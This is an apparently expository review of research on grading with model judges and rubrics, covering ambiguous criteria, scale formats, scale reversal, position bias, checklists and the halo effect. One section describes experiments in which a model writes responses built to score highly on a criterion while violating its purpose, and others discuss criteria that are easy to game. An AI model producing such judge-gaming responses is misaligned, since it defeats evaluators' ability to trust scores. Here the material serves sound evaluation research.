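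Most rating tasks make graders choose one verdict even when they find both reasonable, and this hides the indeterminacy. Suppose 100 people grade the tone of response A. Forty think only "met" is reasonable, 30 think only "not met" is, and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 split evenly, the recorded result is 55 to 45. The result would be the same if 55 people were sure of "met" and 45 were sure of "not met". Yet 70 people in the first panel would accept "met", compared with 55 in the second.

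Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full set of acceptable verdicts from the single verdicts graders give unless the task is fully specified, meaning that graders have an instruction for every case in which several verdicts seem right. One way to specify the task fully is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Another is to add a tie-breaking rule, like the one for doubtful cases in the Lisbon table.

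The problem becomes serious when someone uses human verdicts to choose a model judge. If people and a model assess every response identically, but in doubtful cases people choose "met" and the model chooses "not met", their recorded verdicts will conflict on every doubtful response. The model will then look worse than one that applies the criterion less accurately but resolves doubtful cases as people do. Models differ in how they resolve such cases. On the fluency of news summaries, for example, the estimated probability that a model would also have accepted the positive verdict after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

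Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing a judge, using nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing by agreement on single verdicts sometimes gave a judge that performed up to 31% worse on practical jobs, such as deciding which outputs to block, than the judge chosen by comparing all the verdicts that graders found acceptable. The existing human data contained only single verdicts, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second one, and they tried a range of values based on the models' own behaviour. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how large the error can get under plausible assumptions about people, and finding out how they really break ties would need new data. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to correct most of the error.

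### A missing rule in the Thai bar exam

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They all had the question, the model answer and the official grading regulation. The regulation combines two aspects, whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 to 8 if it is good.

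Three answers to a question about company directors reached the correct conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that, according to the model answer, decided the case. The regulation has no rule for this. All three examiners noticed the omission but disagreed about which category it belonged in. One thought it invalidated the reasoning and gave 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two thought the reasoning was good enough without the section number and gave between 6 and 8.

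The examiners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.36 over the 15 answers but 0.73 without the three contested ones. Three leading models that the researchers studied more closely reached 0.77 and 0.79 on the same two sets, so one missing rule caused nearly all of the gap between people and models.

On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average score of at least 5, near or above the scores of the two lenient examiners. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the three answers 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as convergence on the majority reading. That is roughly right, but the three leading models mostly took a middle course. They gave the most disputed answer 5.5 to 6 points for "acceptable" reasoning, a category that none of the examiners had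 used for it. The majority was also only two of the three examiners, so replacing one of those two might have made the strict reading the majority.

Han and Kim suggested using disagreement among model judges to find ambiguous criteria. On this exam that method could have failed, because the three leading models agreed about as well on the contested question (alpha 0.68) as on the other two (0.79 and 0.67). A larger panel might have caught the problem, since the 26 models' average scores on the contested answers ranged from 2.3 to 8.5. Having two or three experts grade a few answers independently and then discuss their biggest differences would have exposed it at once. One added sentence would then fix it, for example by setting a maximum score for answers that omit the decisive section.

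The regulation helped the models where it had a rule. When the researchers withheld it, the three leading models' alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Withholding the model answer had a larger effect, lowering alpha to 0.47, which suggests that graders depend heavily on having something concrete to check an answer against.

### Damaging rubrics on purpose

It would be useful to know which faults in wording do the most harm. Aich and colleagues took a step towards this by damaging good rubrics in controlled ways. They started with 60 rubrics by human experts, half for professional tasks such as reports and half for technical tasks on a computer's command line. They had first drawn up a list of nine faults by collecting experts' criticisms of 85 other rubrics. One of the nine concerns only the weights. The other eight affect the criteria themselves:

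| Fault | A Lisbon example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | The tour is pleasant. |
| No means of checking | All opening hours are correct. (The rubric has no source.) |
| Several requirements in one | The route is step-free and has rest stops. |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the 200-word limit |
| Too rigid | Each stop starts exactly on the hour. |
| Redundant | The tone is warm. The response sounds friendly. |
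| Easy to game | The response mentions accessibility at least three times. |
| Wrong objective | The plan includes the best nightlife. |

The researchers introduced each fault into half of the criteria of every rubric, and into a quarter and three quarters of the criteria for 15 of them, which made 720 damaged versions. They then calculated 17 measures of quality for each version. The simplest is the content validity ratio, which psychologists have used since 1975. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the ratio is

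(essential votes − half the panel) / half the panel

If four of five panellists call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 if they all do and −1 if none do. GPT-5.5 simulated the panellists in this study, each with a different professional role.

Making criteria easy to game lowered the average of this ratio the most, by 0.80 for the professional tasks and 0.61 for the technical ones. Rigid criteria and criteria with the wrong objective also lowered it sharply. The ratio detected subjective language poorly, presumably because "the tour is pleasant" still names something that a panel would consider essential. Merging two criteria into one should have lowered the average relevance per criterion, but the average rose, since a merged criterion relates to more of the task. Choosing between rubrics by average relevance therefore favours merged criteria, which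 graders find hard to score.

A simple classifier using the changes in the 17 measures named the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly, scored 56.7% and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The comparison is unfair to Claude because the classifier had information about how each damaged rubric differed from its original, while Claude saw only one version and could also answer "none". A person with a new rubric has no undamaged original either, so the 75% is weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

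The larger limitation is that no judge graded any responses with the damaged rubrics. The study shows which faults can be detected in a rubric, but a fault that is hard to detect could still change many verdicts. The experts' undamaged rubrics also had problems. Of the 48 that could be compared with the simulated panel's judgements, 10 tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential.

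### Repairing the text of a criterion

Roy and colleagues tested repairs with judges, using general rubrics. They measured how easily a response could get a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion. One model read the criterion and wrote a response meant to cheat it. A judge scored that response, and another model, which saw neither the score nor the method of attack, decided whether it violated the criterion's purpose. In 46.4% of attempts, the response scored highly and was found to violate that purpose.

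For each criterion, a model then looked at examples of correct and mistaken verdicts and proposed edits from a fixed set:

- a condition saying when the criterion applies;
- a clause naming something that doesn't deserve credit;
- a maximum score for responses with a particular fault;
- a split into smaller criteria;
- a rewrite from abstract to observable terms;
- an example of a response that looks good but should fail;
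- a rule that strength in one respect can't make up for failure in another.

A response that invents a fact could still get the maximum score on a criterion such as "the response is helpful and factual". In the paper's example, a shop assistant fluently promises a 60-day return window when the policy for electronics is 30 days, and a judge with a vague rubric may still score the answer highly. Each revised criterion had to stay under 150 words. The researchers accepted an edit only if it reduced cheating on a separate set of examples and didn't lower agreement between judges by more than a fixed amount.

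After the edits, cheating still succeeded in 36.0% of attempts, down from 46.4%. Agreement between judges barely changed, with an alpha of 0.531 before and 0.519 after. Edits to a rubric can pass a check on one benchmark and still shift a judge's verdicts in another domain.

### Adding examples and adding words

Several of these repairs make a criterion longer, and length has its own risks. Sharma and colleagues tested two ways of adding detail to the criteria in ResearchRubrics. They used macro F1 to measure how closely a model judge matched nine experts who had graded 303 research reports. Macro F1 scores the judge's accuracy on each type of verdict separately and averages the results, so a judge can't do well just by giving the most common verdict. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

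The original criteria contained short examples in brackets, such as a relevant study or policy. The table shows the judge's macro F1 on yes-or-no verdicts for three versions of the criteria: without these examples, with the original wording, and with qualifiers and more examples added by a language model.

| Reports from | No examples | Original, with examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
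| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Examples raised the scores slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 here and by up to 0.04 when the judge could also answer "partially satisfied". Expanding the criteria lowered the scores by 0.15 to 0.22 across the two kinds of verdict. Sharma and colleagues conclude that precision, rather than elaboration, makes a criterion clear, and suggest that the expanded versions had drifted from the original meaning.

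Drift seems a more likely cause than length. The experts presumably graded with the original wording, so a judge that correctly applied a changed criterion would still disagree with them. If a model expands "the report cites a relevant study" into "the report cites a recent, peer-reviewed study and explains its method", a correct verdict under the new version will often be wrong under the original. The same reasoning makes the benefit of examples less certain, since removing them took away information that the experts had. Either way, after asking a model to make a criterion clearer, an author should check that it still passes and fails the same responses.

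### Different words with the same meaning

Ideally, a judge would give a response the same score when a criterion is reworded without changing its meaning. Roy and colleagues tested this on six sources of general rubrics by rewording the criteria in this way and calculating the rank correlation between the old and new scores. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even the most stable source had an average correlation of 0.70, so the order of the responses changed noticeably.

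Some of that instability occurs even when the wording stays the same. When the researchers reran the same judge with the same rubric, it picked a different winner in 13.9% of pairs for the steadiest source, and more often for the others. Anyone who tests a paraphrase should therefore also rerun the original wording, to see how much the scores vary without a change in wording.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rulers, a system designed to reduce the effect of wording. A language model first turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about what counts as evidence. The system saves this checklist and uses it unchanged for every response. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and points to evidence in the text, which software checks where it can. A statistical model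 trained on 200 responses with human scores then converts the results to the human scale.

The paper reports that Rulers gave steadier scores than the comparison methods when the researchers reworded a rubric without changing its meaning. Its scores were also closer to human ones in most tests. On a set of argumentative essays, with GPT-4o as the judge, its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.71, against 0.44 when the judge just read the rubric and gave a score. Much of that gain may come from the 200 human scores, which the simpler method didn't have, although the paper reports that adjusting to those scores doesn't explain the gain on its own.

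The fixed interpretation can still be wrong. If the checklist for the Thai exam had treated a missing section number as disqualifying, Rulers would have marked down every answer that lacked one, without anyone noticing a disagreement. A rubric's author should read the checklist before locking it.

### Reversing the meaning

Verdicts should also change when the meaning of a criterion does. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with health conversations and criteria from HealthBench. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters.

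In one experiment, the response stayed the same and the criterion was reversed, which should turn "met" into "not met" and vice versa. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. In a second experiment, the criterion stayed the same and a model wrote two responses, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases.

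These results are poor, but some of the failures may not be judging errors. A reversed criterion is not always an exact negation. If "advises seeing a doctor today" becomes "advises waiting a week", a response with no advice about timing fails both, so a correct judge would give the same verdict for both. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses. The researchers checked them by hand but acknowledge that badly constructed responses and ambiguous criteria may have contributed to the second result.

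Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. It did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8, even after they corrected for the imbalance between the two verdicts. They see this as a sign that a rubric's wording influences the verdict independently of the response, and they recommend that benchmarks try to remove such signals.

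That recommendation goes too far, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher can often predict which exam questions most pupils will get wrong without reading any answers, and that doesn't make the questions biased. Responses will fail a criterion that requires the right drug and starting dose more often than one that requires a polite tone, and a classifier can learn this from the wording. Removing every such signal would mean making all criteria equally difficult, which would make the rubric worse. The researchers accept that difficulty could explain the predictions, and they ran the reversal experiments partly for that reason. A more direct test would be to train the same classifier on verdicts from human experts. If it predicted the judge's verdicts much better than the experts', that would suggest the judge is biased.

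The reversal results are stronger evidence, but mainly about small judge models. In Hong and colleagues' tests on essays, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that read the rubric and gave a score reached a kappa of 0.20 with human scores, while the 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.48. With the Rulers checklist and adjustment, the gap nearly closed, with the smaller model reaching 0.68 and the larger 0.72. Small models seem to have particular trouble applying a rubric without help.

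Stronger judges respond to the text of the criteria. On RubricBench, every judge did much better with human criteria than with its own, which couldn't happen if the judges ignored the criteria. *RubricRobustness* also found that HealthBench and WildBench scores fell sharply when the researchers negated sentences in the responses. But average scores can fall even when some verdicts that should change don't, and the judges in Chen and colleagues' study missed most of the edits that called for a different verdict.

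The figures of 16.8% and 32.2% probably overstate the problem for current leading models, though by how much is uncertain. The test is easy to repeat. A rubric author can take 50 criteria, write an exact negation of each, run the intended judge on the same responses with both versions, and read the cases where the verdict stayed the same.

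## Choosing the rating scale

After wording a criterion, the rubric's author has to decide which answers graders may give. The Lisbon criterion, for example, requires the plan to name somewhere to sit at least once in every 45 minutes of walking. A plan with four 45-minute stretches might name a seat in only three of them.

| Format | What the grader does | Result for this plan | What the result leaves out |
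|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Decides whether the plan meets the whole requirement | Not met | The three stretches that have a seat |
| Ordered scale with level descriptions | Finds the description that fits best, such as "3: most stretches have a seat, but not all" | 3 out of 4 | Which stretch has no seat |
| Bare number from 1 to 5 | Decides what each number means, then picks one | Perhaps 3, perhaps 4 | What the grader meant by the number |
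| Unordered category | Picks a label, such as "mostly cafés", "mostly benches" or "no seats" | Mostly cafés | Whether there are enough seats |

With a yes/no verdict, this plan gets the same result as a plan with no seats at all. An ordered scale separates the two, but it also gives graders more borders to disagree about, since a four-level scale has three borders instead of one. If the levels are only numbers, graders also have to decide for themselves what each number means. One may take off a single point for the missing seat, while another thinks that one long stretch without a rest ruins the walk for this user.

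Unordered categories suit answers that can't be ranked from worse to better, such as "too short" and "too long". The rubric's author then has to give each label a value, and Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software lets each option have its own value between 0 and 1. They deliberately left out continuous scores. They note that model judges asked for a direct score can cluster on one number, such as 3 out of 5, and give tied whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. A judge may therefore use far fewer than 100 levels on a scale from 1 to 100.

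Graders need separate answers for partial fulfilment and for doubt. "Partially satisfied", which ResearchRubrics allows, would fit the plan with three seats. "Cannot assess" would fit a plan that includes "pause at the viewpoint" when the grader doesn't know whether the viewpoint has a bench. If graders can't say that they don't know, some will give a middle score, which could then mean either a half-good plan or an unclear one. Autorubric has a setting that gives partial credit for "cannot assess", which creates the same confusion in the total, though the original verdict stays on record.

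### Results from a rubric with mixed formats

CHARM-100 is the set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote to test a rubric with several formats. Some responses combine good and bad qualities, such as natural writing and wrong facts, so a judge can't do well just by forming one overall impression. The judge was Gemini-3-Flash, and its verdicts matched the reference labels as follows:

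| Criterion | Format | Exact match | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes/no | 87.0% | – |
| Satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, specificity | Ordered | 38–58% | 85–93% |
| Response length | Unordered | 81.0% | – |

Exact match favours formats with fewer answers, so the first two rows don't show that yes/no criteria work better. Random guessing is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. The formats also cover different aspects, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than satisfaction. Separating the effect of the format from the effect of the aspect would require grading the same aspect both ways.

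Correcting for chance doesn't make the comparison fair. Kappa was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for naturalness, which reverses the order, but the naturalness figure is quadratic-weighted. That weighting gives partial credit for near misses, which are impossible on a yes/no criterion like factual accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore describe the results as error profiles for particular criteria and don't rank the formats.

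Their other experiments show how much yes/no results vary. The same judge was right on only 78.0% of 819 yes/no decisions about college chemistry answers, or 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. A criterion's difficulty seems to affect accuracy at least as much as its format does.

Response length was rated using an unordered category, and the judge found 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. A yes/no criterion such as "the length is appropriate" would have combined the two kinds of error, and a developer might not have noticed that the judge was missing most of the responses that were too long.

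### Three, five or seven levels

A cleaner way to study scales is to change only the number of levels, keeping the criteria and responses the same. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, using seven model judges and a set of chatbot dialogues called Topical-Chat. The original rubric rated naturalness, coherence and engagingness on three-point scales, and they also tried five and seven points.

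Item response theory comes from exam design, where it estimates a pupil's hidden ability from a set of answers. Here the hidden quantity is the quality of a response. In the version the researchers used, the probability that a judge gives a response at least score k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

θ is the quality of the response. β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α says how sharply that chance rises as quality improves. Each judge scored the responses with the original prompt and with three trivial variations, containing typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The model then estimated one θ for each response and separate values of α and β for each version of the prompt.

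From these estimates the researchers calculated

marginal reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation reflects differences between responses and 20% is measurement error. Across the seven judges and three criteria, the published values average 0.80 on the three-point scale and 0.93 on both the five-point and seven-point scales. The seven-point values varied more, from 0.81 to 0.97, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 for the five-point values.

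The gain looks larger in Choi and colleagues' slides, where reliability rises from about 0.71 to 0.93, but their average for the original scale includes two yes/no criteria that the five- and seven-point averages leave out. One of these, understandability, had a reliability of only 0.34 to 0.53, depending on the judge.

Some of the gain from extra levels is nearly automatic, because with only three levels, responses of quite different quality have to share a score. Five levels give a more precise idea of quality if the judge uses them consistently. For the same reason, a single yes/no verdict on a broad quality like understandability gives little information, especially if most responses pass. Since this is a measure of reliability, not validity, the result supports five levels over three for separating responses but doesn't show that people would separate them the same way.

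Choi and colleagues also tested more detailed criteria. They measured how much a judge's use of the scale shifted between the four versions of the prompt, where 0 means no shift and anything below 0.1 counts as acceptable. More detail lowered the average shift from 0.22 to 0.16 but left reliability, which reflects how well the judges tell responses apart, at about 0.70.

The paper describes a further improvement when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average over the seven judges, 0.17, doesn't show one. Llama-4-Maverick improved from 0.16 to 0.06, but GPT-4o-mini got worse, from 0.15 to 0.33.

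### Reversing the scale

The numbers on a scale are supposed to be mere labels for the descriptions. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same judgement if "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges and five benchmarks:

1. The judge scores each response on the normal scale, where 5 is excellent and 1 is very poor.
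2. The judge scores the same response with the numbers reversed and the criterion unchanged.
3. The researchers map the reversed score back to the normal scale:

   mapped score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

4. The judge scores the response on the normal scale again, which shows how often its scores change when nothing else does.

On a five-point scale, subtracting a reversed score from 6 maps it back to the original scale. If a judge gives a response 4 on the original scale and 2 on the reversed one, the mapped score is 4 and the two judgements agree. If it gives 4 both times, the mapped score is 2, so reversing the numbering has changed the judgement from good to poor.

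The last step matters because model judges vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to make them deterministic. The researchers therefore subtract:

deficit = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between the first normal run and the mapped scores

They treat a deficit above 0.02 as a practically meaningful effect of direction. The deficit exceeded that threshold in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and was never negative. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval was also entirely above zero.

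Two judges on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, show why the repeat run is needed:

| Judge | Agreement after reversal | Agreement on a repeat run | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Gemma almost always reproduces its own scores on a repeat run, so nearly all of its disagreement after reversal comes from the new numbering. Most of gpt-5.4's disagreement would have occurred without the reversal. The two judges look equally robust if the repeat run is left out. Gemma ranked second of the seven judges by agreement after reversal and sixth by deficit.

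A bigger model didn't always do better; the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had larger deficits than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks. The effect also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when grading a summary's consistency with the source article, and most affected when grading its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something external to check against, but they offer this only as a hypothesis, since safety was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark despite having fairly explicit criteria.

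They also say that the results fundamentally challenge the reliability of ordinary scores, which is probably too strong. Most scales a model has seen run upwards, so the reversed scale could be causing most of the mistakes, and a person marking in a hurry might make the same ones. In a check with GPT-4o-mini, agreement between repeat runs fell only from 90% on the normal scale to 87% on the reversed one, while agreement between the two scales was 65%. The judge therefore applies the reversed scale almost as consistently as the normal one but reaches different scores.

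The reversed direction sometimes works better than the normal one. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, Gemma was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate with two reversed runs than with two normal ones. On SummEval, however, its normal scores matched human ratings slightly better than its reversed scores did.

The proposed remedy is to score in both directions, convert the reversed score back to the normal scale and average the two. The averaged score agreed better with human ratings than a single normal run in 13 of 14 cases. On the benchmarks with known winners, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, by up to about 3 points. But some of the improvement may come from the averaging itself, since averaging any two runs reduces noise and allows half-points, which break ties between responses.

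An appendix compares averaging one normal and one reversed run with averaging two runs in the same direction. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of 20 settings. It is still reasonable when nobody knows which direction works better for the judge, because it avoids relying entirely on the worse one. Anyone who can test the judge on a few hundred human-scored responses could find out which to use.

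### The labels and order of the levels

A judge may also react to smaller changes in how the scale looks. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began to study this after they added an example of a response that scored 4 to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant, and the scores of other, unrelated responses shifted.

The table gives the share of scores that changed when the levels of a rubric, numbered 1 to 5 in ascending order, were either reordered or relabelled with letter grades or Roman numerals. The scores are for BiGGen Bench, a collection of 2,780 responses with human scores.

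| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

These figures overstate the effect of the prompt changes, because Li and colleagues didn't rerun the judges with the original prompt to see how many scores would change anyway. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on the same benchmark, Gemma-4-31B changed 3% of its scores between identical runs and gpt-5-mini changed 19%. For a judge whose scores vary as much as gpt-5-mini's, a change of 20% would be almost no evidence that the prompt had an effect. The 46% for Qwen3-8B is hard to explain by variation between runs alone.

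Most of the changes were by a single level and made little difference to accuracy. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the ordinary format and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the four variants. Li and colleagues recommend departing from convention, for example with letter grades or a descending order, but the gains are small and depend on the model. Roman numerals mostly helped GPT-4o and mostly hurt the two Qwen models, so it is worth testing an unconventional format on each judge before adopting it.

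Adding a reference answer to the prompt had a much larger effect. When the answer was labelled as worth 5, between 35% and 49% of the scores changed, and most judges' scores moved closer to human scores. When it was labelled with a lower score, several judges gave scores closer to that one. If a rubric has room for only one example, a top-scoring answer is the safest choice.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of order more directly. It compares choosing a level to answering a multiple-choice question, where a judge may favour an option because of its place in the list. The study used ten orders of a five-level scale, so that every level appeared twice in every position. A judge with no preference for any position would then choose each one 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first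 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last, 28% to 17%, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost evenly.

The bias also depended on the number of levels. Xu and colleagues tried two, three, five and nine levels, and five of the six judges were least biased with three or five. Gemma-3-27B was nearly twice as biased with nine levels as with five. Together with Choi and colleagues' results, this makes five levels a sensible default for an ordered scale. It also complicates the case for yes/no verdicts, since five of the six judges were more biased with two levels than with five. A judge biased towards the last option will choose "not met" more often when that comes last.

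Telling the judges to ignore the order of the levels barely changed the bias. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut it by about a third. The most dependable fix was to score each response several times with the levels in different orders and average the results. For the judges that benefited, using three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from using ten, and five gave about 85%. Averaging improved agreement with human scores mainly for the judges with a strong bias.

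This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' advice to avoid random orders, because they scored each response in only one random order. Random ordering lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.48. A single shuffle turns a consistent bias into noise, and only averaging over several shuffles reduces that noise. Autorubric shuffles the options by default, which stops a position from favouring the same level every time but doesn't make any one score more accurate.

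Xu and colleagues also found that averaging over ten orders, instead of using one fixed order, changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes probably only broke ties. With a fixed order, a judge tends to repeat the same whole number, so several of the four competing responses may tie for first until averaging over different orders separates them. The finding still matters to anyone who picks a single winner by score, because many of those winners had little or no lead.

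### Splitting a scale into yes/no questions

A rubric author who likes the clarity of yes/no verdicts but wants more than two levels can ask several yes/no questions about one aspect. Five questions give six possible totals, from none to five. *CheckEval*, which came up earlier as a way of generating criteria, is the best-documented method of this type. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, describe three stages:

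- People divide each aspect into smaller parts. Fluency, for example, might become formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
- They write a yes/no question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, and a filter removes those that overlap or don't fit the aspect.
- The judge answers the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

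The questions people wrote seem to account for most of the method's agreement with human scores. On SummEval, the average correlation with those scores was 0.48 with the full method and 0.46 without the questions that GPT-4o added.

Lee and colleagues used 12 judges to compare *CheckEval* with G-Eval, which asks for a single score on a scale. The table gives rank correlations with human scores on SummEval.

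| Judge | G-Eval | *CheckEval* |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The checklist mostly helped judges that did badly with the scale, and the two that already did well gained little. On Topical-Chat, Mistral-Small did worse with the checklist, its correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.47.

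The effect on agreement between judges was much larger. Krippendorff's alpha across all 12 judges rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval. Some of that gain could come from the change of format alone, because agreement on many small yes/no answers differs from agreement on one five-level score, but Lee and colleagues say a separate check ruled this out as the full explanation. People also applied the checklist fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.53 among three annotators on the relevance of 100 summaries. Each annotator had to give about 10,000 answers, which is too much work for most projects.

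A shorter checklist can save time. *CheckEval* had about 25 questions for each aspect, many of which won't matter for a particular response. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* describes a method that asks only the yes/no questions relevant to a given health query. Both experts and non-experts agreed more often when they used these questions than when they used conventional rating scales, and grading took about half as long. Google Research reports that dropping the irrelevant questions from the full list more than halved the grading time, while agreement stayed high.

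Other methods write separate questions for each prompt. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes how TICK generates a checklist from the user's instructions and how a model can use the answers to improve its own response. *AutoChecklist* (2026) is a software library that collects ten such published methods so that people can compare them.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a model's judgements, either when it compares two responses or when it scores one. The questions that made judgements worse often resembled ones people had written, so the checklist's author can't easily spot them by reading the list.

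Splitting a scale into yes-or-no questions seems most useful when a grader can check the parts of an aspect separately, when the judge is weak, or when several judges have to agree. It is less useful when the parts are themselves matters of degree. "Does each sentence convey a clear meaning?" gets the same "no" for one muddled sentence as for ten. Lee and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem with longer texts, where the first half may be coherent and the second half confused. For longer texts, a rubric author could ask the question about each part separately, or keep an ordered scale with a level for "clear in most places".

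## Grading the aspects together or one at a time

A model judge can score all aspects of a response in one reply or each aspect in a separate reply. Both methods are analytic. Autorubric sends a separate request for each aspect by default, mainly to avoid the halo effect. The warm tone of a Lisbon tour, for example, might otherwise make the judge less strict about the stairs.

### The halo effect and real correlation

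The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying officers' ratings of soldiers. Ratings of qualities as different as physique, intelligence and leadership were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. Thorndike concluded that the officers' general opinion of a man affected how they rated each of his qualities. A bad impression can also lower scores across qualities, which psychologists sometimes call the horn effect.

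Correlated scores don't prove that a grader has this problem, because good responses are often good in several ways. A chatbot with enough information about Lisbon to get the opening hours right is also more likely to identify which streets have steps. Even a fair grader would then give correlated scores for accuracy and accessibility.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four model judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. The judge compared each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In a single reply, it rated the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of aspects, so the five aspects behaved almost like one.

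A halo effect could produce this, but so could real differences in quality. The models that wrote the answers ranged from GPT-4 to a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters, which was presumably worse at nearly everything. The wording of the criteria also overlapped. Correctness included following the prompt's instructions about style, and the judge was told that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

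When Feuer and colleagues had judges grade each aspect in isolation, the scores changed greatly but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that grading all the aspects at once didn't cause the problems they found. The stable ranking only partly supports that conclusion, since a model that is worse at everything would rank last either way.

### How much of the verdict the aspects explain

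Feuer and colleagues also measured how well a judge's five aspect scores predict its own overall verdict. They fitted the equation

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

and calculated the share of the variation in verdicts that it explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their average)

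They also tried a version with squares and products of the aspect scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way, and used whichever version explained more. The rest is unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variation in the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
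| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The paper concludes that many judges don't follow their own rubric, but part of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. Judges were instructed to think about how much each aspect should count for the particular question, while the equation uses the same weights for every question, so a judge that followed the instruction well would look inconsistent.

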